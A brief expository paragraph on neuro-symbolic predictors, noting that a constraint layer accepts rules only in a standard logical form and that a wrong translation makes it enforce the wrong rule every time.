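Even a clear rule has to be translated into logic. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* notes that one well-known type of layer accepts constraints only as formulas in a standard logical form. If the translation is wrong, the layer will enforce the wrong rule every time.
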